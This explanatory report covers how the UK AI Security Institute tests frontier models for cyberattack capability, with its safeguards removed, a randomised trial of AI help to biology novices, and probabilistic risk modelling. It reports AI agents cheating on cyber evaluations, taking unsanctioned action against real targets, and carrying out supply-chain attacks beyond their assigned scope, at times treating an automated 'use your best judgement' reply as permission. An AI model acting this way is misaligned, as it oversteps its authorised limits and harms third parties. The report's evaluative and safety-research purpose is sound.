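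AISI also removes safeguards for some capability tests. OpenAI describes one range test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which AISI disabled the classifiers that normally screen cyber requests, to measure the model's underlying capability, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. The underlying capability matters if someone later bypasses the safeguards or steals the model. Realistic conditions also carry risks. Agents in AISI's cyber testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed its security arrangements.

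A failed run is weak evidence that a model cannot complete an attack, because the model may have had too few tokens, poor tools or bad luck. Even ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections, so AISI warned in April that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower.

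A successful run is stronger evidence than a failed one, because flawed elicitation cannot make a model solve a range that is beyond its ability. But a flaw in the range can let a model succeed where it would fail on a real network. The model may find a shortcut that a real network would not have, or succeed only because nobody is defending the range.

### From an undefended network to a hardened one

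The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks defensive software that real companies often have. A model is also not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once somebody had given it access to the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

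AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and it began building harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it published results for "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Zero Energy has stronger controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

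GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The exact method used earlier gives a success rate of at least 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and at least 72% for GPT-6 Astra under these conditions. These results are much firmer than three successes in ten.

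The new range is therefore already too easy for success rates to rank the two Astra models, but they still differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore measured what an attacker can do after getting partway in, and did not show whether the models could have got that far by themselves. AISI plans to test future versions from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

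Other limitations resemble those of the earlier range. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no security team or AI system responded to the attack. The network was also small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. However, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

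Estimating risk from these results would also require the other parts of the chain described earlier, such as how many attackers could use the models without safeguards and how quickly defenders would notice the attacks. It also helps to know how soon similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download. In mid-2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would appear between about January and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, but it gives defenders a better idea of how much time they have than the range result alone.

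### Attacks that nobody requested

In the range tests, AISI tells the model to attack. Even capability tests, however, provide some evidence of a model's propensity to attack systems that nobody asked it to attack. In July 2026, AISI said that every model it had tested attempted to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as pursuing a goal by stepping outside the agreed scope or doing something the instructions forbid. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

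AISI tested for this behaviour directly in September. It gave models a security-testing assignment in a simulation and recorded whether they went beyond it by carrying out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, and the simulation contained no live systems.

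Unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The two older models never asked. AISI then changed the instructions to limit the assignment to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet.

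The difference in completion rates between the models may also partly reflect ability. A low rate can mean that a model tried and failed, and the rate would probably rise with capability even if the models' inclinations stayed the same. However, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, which makes it less likely that skill is the whole explanation.

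By contrast, OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be true, because OpenAI averaged over a large sample of ordinary work, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to create situations where an attack was tempting. A model can behave better on average but worse in unusual situations, which may matter more if the damage there is much greater.

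The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that the model may have detected that its environment was simulated. This could have made it less careful, since no one would be harmed, or more careful, since the simulation might be a test. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real targets. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, based on its review of the transcripts and on earlier incidents.

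AISI recommended not relying on the model's own restraint alone. It noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, and said that sandboxing (confining an agent to an isolated environment) and monitoring may also be necessary. A test based on past incidents checks for known failures, so it can miss new kinds. AISI described finding these as an urgent and open technical question.

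### An institute without legal powers

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name at the Munich Security Conference. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the change matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and stressed that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. The new name emphasised risks such as cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, but AISI also studies other subjects, including AI persuasion and whether models would sabotage safety research.

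The institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, including people who previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI. Recruiting such staff is difficult because private companies pay more. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* also cites rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance, which can keep experts who have not lived long in Britain out of classified discussions.

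AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department and moved the institute into his new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, oversees the institute.

The institute remains a research body and cannot order a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that giving it this power would require legislation. Companies have some reason to sign voluntary agreements with it, since they get help from a specialised team. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI says its work with the two government bodies led to stronger safeguards for widely used products. Its examples include joint attempts to defeat its protections against biological misuse.

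Early access is particularly valuable for the tests described above. If AISI finds a problem before release, the developer can fix it before customers are exposed to it. After release, AISI could test many models as an ordinary customer, but they would normally still have the safeguards that AISI wants removed when it measures capability.

### The access dispute of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting AISI test it, although it had given access to similar organisations in the United States. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1 after the launch, so AISI could not buy access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that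 Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. He also wrote that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

The dispute widened on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by the time its article was published.

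On 12 October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it is unclear from his statement whether AISI had received each of the models in dispute. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he describes several weeks of work with the US government and the developers to retain pre-release access to the most powerful models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

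Asked how secure the arrangement was, Narayan said he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In December, AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled, so it must have had close cooperation from OpenAI again. But the agreements are still voluntary, and the September episode suggests that a foreign government can interrupt them even when the developers are willing to continue.

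Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, argue that AISI should depend less on privileged access, help build up British testing firms, and do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. This would make the institute more useful during another interruption, but it would not replace early testing. By AISI's own mid-2026 estimate, its knowledge of cyber capability would be four to seven months behind the frontier if it could study only open-weight models. In that much time, AISI went from seeing one model sometimes finish its range The Last Ones to replacing the range with something much harder.

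### Other institutes and shared methods

Several other governments have created similar bodies. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network that has connected them since 2024. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

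The network works mainly on testing methods. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it presented its first best-practice guidance, written mostly for independent evaluators. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and improve elicitation over repeated attempts, as well as what records to keep. These details greatly affect results, as AISI's token limits illustrate. If one institute allows 2.5 million tokens and another allows 100 million, their scores for the same model could differ widely even if both report them accurately.

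Members have also published papers on open questions. Singapore's institute considers how to test a complete AI system in realistic use rather than the model alone. Such tests would complement AISI's range tests, which remove safeguards that most users would encounter. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. For evaluators with limited resources, France's institute recommends first asking which result would change somebody's decision, and starting with light tests.

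Much of the practical cooperation happens between pairs of institutes. AISI and its American counterpart together tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. In July 2026 they assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Under an agreement signed in May 2026, the British and Australian institutes share information on the capabilities of frontier models and can exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. AISI also publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. Sharing the software makes it easier for institutes to repeat each other's tests, but they still need access to the model being tested.

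AISI has also begun to advise the companies that build the models. On 12 October 2026, the day of Narayan's speech, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out AISI's view of the emerging challenges for frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how it will work with industry and others to develop those practices. AISI has no authority to impose them. In the speech, Narayan announced amendments to a planned cyber security law. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the amendments cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses and the review of serious AI incidents. The changes listed in the article do not include a right for AISI to test a model before release.

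## A randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology

AISI's cyber ranges measure what an AI agent can do by itself. But in a biological attack, somebody would have to do the laboratory work by hand, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much AI helps that person. Measuring uplift requires a control group of people who attempt the same work without AI.

A trial in the summer of 2025 shows why a control group matters. After eight weeks, 69% of the novices who could consult AI models had learned to keep cells alive and growing in a laboratory, as had 55% of those who had only the internet. Without the second figure, the first would have looked alarming, because experts had expected the skill to be hard to learn without a teacher. Random assignment also matters, because if people could choose whether to use AI, the keener ones might choose it more often, and the comparison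 would partly measure their keenness.

Question-and-answer tests have no such comparison, but they are a large part of the evidence on biological risk. In 2025 Epoch AI counted them as about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests score only the model's answers, and no person takes part. Experts usually write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. A written test also can't measure manual skill.

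These tests were still useful while models did worse than experts, because a low score helped to rule out a risk. The tests stopped serving this purpose in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a member of the trial team recounts in a post for METR (2026).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. The novices with AI did better than the other novices, and even better than experts. This shows that AI helped novices answer questions and plan, but testing whether it also helps them do laboratory work requires a separate experiment.

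### The design of the trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment to date. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use AI and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

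The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The strongest models at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to an arm. The team blocked AI tools in the internet arm. Four people in that arm still reported occasional use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

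Using only harmless materials, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which arm of the trial they came from. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which arm.

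### The results

Four people in the AI arm completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet arm. Hong and colleagues report the results for individual tasks mostly as ratios and differences, and the counts below are derived from those.

| Outcome | AI arm (77 people) | Internet arm (76 people) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
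| Using a pipette accurately | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The main result had a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, four or more of the nine completers would be in the AI arm about 76% of the time.

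The AI arm did better on four of the five single tasks. The evidence is strongest for growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded, compared with 63% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. That result deserves some caution, because the team did not adjust for testing several outcomes, and excluding people who missed more sessions weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

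The team also divided four of the tasks, all except pipetting, into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached the step. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, though it did not clearly help them finish.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis after the fact. A Bayesian model starts from a loose assumption about which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. Theirs pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. It estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate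 is above 1 even though the AI arm had fewer completions, because the model also uses data from the tasks where AI users did better.

The pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial. It is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, because the team chose it after seeing how few people finished, and it generalises from five tasks to a "typical" one.

### How large an effect the trial could miss

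The trial's size made sense for the results that the team expected. It had assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. For 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, z₂ is 1.282. The assumed rates give an n of about 72, close to the 75 that the team planned for.

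If AI instead doubled a success rate of 6.6% to 13.2%, the same formula gives a required sample of about 350 people in each arm, more than four times as many as took part. The internet arm had five completions, so the AI arm would have needed 13, a rate more than two and a half times as high, for a significant result under the trial's own test.

Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the chance was 73%.

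The trial is much more informative about the very large effects that people had predicted. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. The trial's planners had assumed a gain of 21.6 points, and a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 15. The data fit badly with both figures, at least for these models and users.

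This null result therefore supports the conclusion that AI did not enable a large share of novices to do the whole sequence within eight weeks, but it does not show that AI made no difference. Whether a gain of up to seven percentage points would matter depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success could do. If a success could kill many thousands of people, a few extra successes per hundred attempts would be a very serious increase in risk.

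However, the absolute rates don't apply directly to an attacker. The work was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask another person for help or study the techniques outside the sessions.

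### Practical skill or old models

Some of the evidence from the trial fits the interpretation that practical skill is the barrier, and that models which answer exam questions well can't supply it. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because video is better than text at showing how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to see AI as less helpful, while people in the internet arm increasingly believed it would have helped them.

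The results for single tasks fit this reading less well. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on skills that people learn from a mentor, but more than half of the internet arm managed it, and AI users did better still. Both arms did badly at assembling DNA, and the participants' chat records show a problem of knowledge. The AI arm sent in its first requests for materials sooner but wasn't noticeably quicker to get them right, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Better models could remove such errors without teaching anyone manual skill. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of them.

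Critics of the reassuring reading therefore emphasise the age of the models. They also object that four hours of training is short, and that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. People who used AI more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But heavy users are not necessarily skilled users, and the trial can't show what well-trained users would have achieved. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

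The METR post takes a middle position. Its author thinks the trial is good evidence that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and reports that several people lowered their estimates somewhat. The author also values the trial's measurement of what novices can do without AI, because experts had disagreed about this. But a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and people may need months to learn to use a new model well or to build tools around it.

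Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist with AI may be far more dangerous. A trial of trained biologists would be harder to run, because they are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and the research needs stricter oversight.

No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, partly because such trials are slow. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR author proposes a trial about every six months, not tied to any model's release, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Companies could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials. The author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than funding.

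### Deciding without a conclusive trial

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such evidence exists. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began, it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic describes this as a precaution, because the model's improved test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would significantly help people with a basic scientific education.

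The trial later included Opus 4, without its classifiers, and found no large effect. In September 2026 Anthropic said its evaluations from the previous year showed that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic probably introduced the protections before they were strictly needed, but this gave it time to improve them before it had stronger models. The METR author recommends this approach, since good classifiers take months to build.

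Anthropic now uses two thresholds. hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, defines the lower one, CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist, while CB-2 covers new ones.

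Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. CB-1 concerns much the same people as the 2025 trial, but the reasons Anthropic gave were about the model's answers. It said the model provided specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time, and combined knowledge from several fields well. The company added classifiers, access controls and security measures, and called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

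That judgement relies on the safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company conceded that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. It used another model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

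Strict safeguards also block legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut its biology blocks on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. A company can loosen or tighten safeguards in this way while it controls access to the model, but not after it publishes the weights. An inconclusive trial is therefore a weaker basis for releasing an open-weight model than for releasing one with controlled access.

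### The threshold for novel weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* still said that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and Anthropic added protections against both kinds of misuse, according to gentic.news.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, then changed the definition of CB-2. The Next Web reports that the earlier wording required a model to "significantly help" with novel weapons. The new wording requires it to substitute for the scarce experts that such a project needs. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this ignores other ways a model could make novel weapons easier to produce. The objection is fair, because a model that made a team of experts twice as fast without replacing any of them could increase the risk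 a great deal and remain below the threshold.

The evidence on CB-2 also depends heavily on the judgement of a few people. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic relied mainly on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model and judged its strategic sense, ideas and technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The model also did a biological design task, limited to two hours and one million tokens, and might have scored better with a larger budget. Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of CB-2 is plausible, but a panel this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

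Outside reviewers can check such a judgement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has carried out a pilot review of the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report. SecureBio describes how an assessor could see all the non-public data behind a determination, get answers to follow-up questions, and then publish conclusions. Anthropic has disclosed no such review for Mythos 5.1, although it gave outside groups a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

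SecureBio is well qualified for the work but not wholly separate from it. It helped develop several of the automated tests Anthropic uses, including long virology tasks and a test of whether a model can evade DNA-synthesis companies' screening, according to hugobowne in *SecureBio*. Its staff also helped with the 2025 trial, as did employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the trial's funders, had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although funders had no authority over the design. The blinding and the public analysis code make it unlikely that these ties distorted the trial's results. The reviewer's independence matters more in a review of confidential evidence, because others can't check it as easily.

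## Estimating the probability and size of harm with a risk model

The biology trial measured how AI changes the chance of success, which is only one input to a risk model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into two parts: building scenarios that trace each step from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is. In their view, a capability score is an input to this work, not its result.

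### How nuclear power and aviation do it

The method comes from industries where the worst accidents are too rare for their probability to be estimated by counting them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees, to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study's analysts broke each accident into smaller failures, gave each failure a probability and combined the probabilities. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment.

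A fault tree traces an accident back to its causes and shows whether one cause is enough or several must occur together. An event tree starts with an initial event and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail.

In an example with invented figures, a reactor loses its outside electricity once in ten years and has two backup generators. Each generator fails to start 2% of the time, so both fail by coincidence 0.04% of the time. Contaminated fuel, which would stop both at once, has a probability of 0.1%. Adding these probabilities in the fault tree gives about a 0.14% chance of having no backup power. The event tree starts with the loss of outside power and follows what could happen next. If the crew fails to restore electricity in time in one case out of ten, the core overheats 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.1 times a year, or about once in 70,000 years. Contaminated fuel accounts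 for about 70% of that risk, and an analyst who assumed that the generators fail independently would miss it.

Aviation engineers tend to start from a limit on the probability of failure, such as one in a billion for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. They work out how reliable each part must be to stay within that limit, and use fault trees to check the design. American rules also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees of this kind. Developers can't yet give comparable guarantees for advanced AI, because its behaviour comes from training rather than part-by-part design.

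### Adapting the tools to AI

Six tools from these industries are useful for AI. The last column gives one possible use of each.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Possible use with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | An accident, its causes and their probabilities | The combinations of causes that are sufficient, and the accident's probability | Finding the ways a criminal could get a model without safeguards |
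| Event tree | A first event and the chance that each later barrier works | The probability of each outcome | Following an agent that leaves its assigned network, past isolation, monitoring and human intervention |
| System-theoretic process analysis | The losses to avoid, and a map of who or what controls each part of a system | Unsafe instructions and rules to prevent them, without probabilities | Checking who can approve an agent's actions |
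| Bayesian network | Variables, the links between them and conditional probabilities | A probability for each variable, which changes with new evidence | Revising an estimate of crime when a test score changes |
| Structured expert elicitation | Precise questions, background evidence and experts' judgements | Best guesses with ranges | Estimating quantities for which no data exist |
| Monte Carlo simulation | A range of values for each input | A range of values for the total | Showing how uncertain an estimated loss is |

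System-theoretic process analysis, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson helped develop, is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. One example is the automated reply in AISI's September test that told GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement. Nothing had broken, but the agent had asked for permission to attack, and the reply left the decision to the agent. A fault tree that covers only component failures would miss this.

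Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, suit attacks in which each stage depends on the one before, and they let an assessor add evidence as it arrives. Their drawback is that they can require many probabilities. A step that depends on three yes-or-no conditions requires eight, and one that depends on ten requires 1,024, unless the assessor simplifies the links.

Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can list the ways a system could fail before it does. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models because they work in open-ended settings, reason in ways that outsiders cannot inspect and can hide their own errors. One adaptation is the PRA for AI framework by Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and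 the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system, and consider harms that could come from the system's incompetence as well as its competence. The assessment produces a report card with bands of risk and a record of the assumptions.

Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. The framework's checklist should make known types of hazard harder to overlook, but the bands still depend on the assessors' judgement.

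### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 100 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, which has three steps with success probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected annual loss is

attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × loss per success

where each p is the chance of passing a step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. AI help then raises the number of attempts to 150 and the chance of passing the second step to 0.5.

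| Case | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 million | $18 million |
| With AI | 150 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $2 million | $45 million |
| With AI, second step at 0.35 | 150 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.5 × $2 million | $31.5 million |
| With AI, second step at 0.8 | 150 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $2 million | $72 million |
| With AI, last two steps dependent | 150 × 0.6 × 0.34 × $2 million | $61.2 million |

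In the main case, AI adds $27 million to the loss. If experts can say only that the second step's probability is between 0.35 and 0.8, the added loss could be anywhere from $13.5 million to $54 million.

The last row changes only how the steps are related. Suppose half the firms are weakly defended, so the second and third steps each succeed 80% of the time, and half are well defended, so each succeeds 20% of the time. The first step works equally well on both. Each later step still succeeds 50% of the time on average, but the chance that both succeed is (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2, or 34%, rather than the 25% expected if the steps were independent. Attempts that get past the second step are mostly against weak firms, so 68% of them also pass the third. A laboratory test of the third step alone, on a fair sample of networks, would find a 50% success rate and lead to an estimate that is too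 low.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with several uncertain inputs at once. A program draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the number of attempts and the loss per success each have a 90% range from a third of the best guess to three times it. If the errors are independent and lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for the total runs from about $9.5 million to $213 million. The median is still $45 million, but the high results pull the average up to about $70 million. Multiplying best guesses can therefore understate the expected loss even if every guess is reasonable.

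### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cybercrime

The most detailed public attempt to do this for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They chose combinations of attacker, target and method that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become worse with AI. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.

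They first estimated a baseline without useful AI. Their published example covers ransomware attacks by criminal groups of about ten people on firms with 75 to 250 employees.

| Baseline input | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
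| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The low and high estimates are 5th and 95th percentiles. Murray and colleagues broke the probability of success into the chance of passing each step. The most likely values for nine of the steps were between 50% and 90%, and these multiply to 6.4%. Multiplying all the factors gives about $102 million a year.

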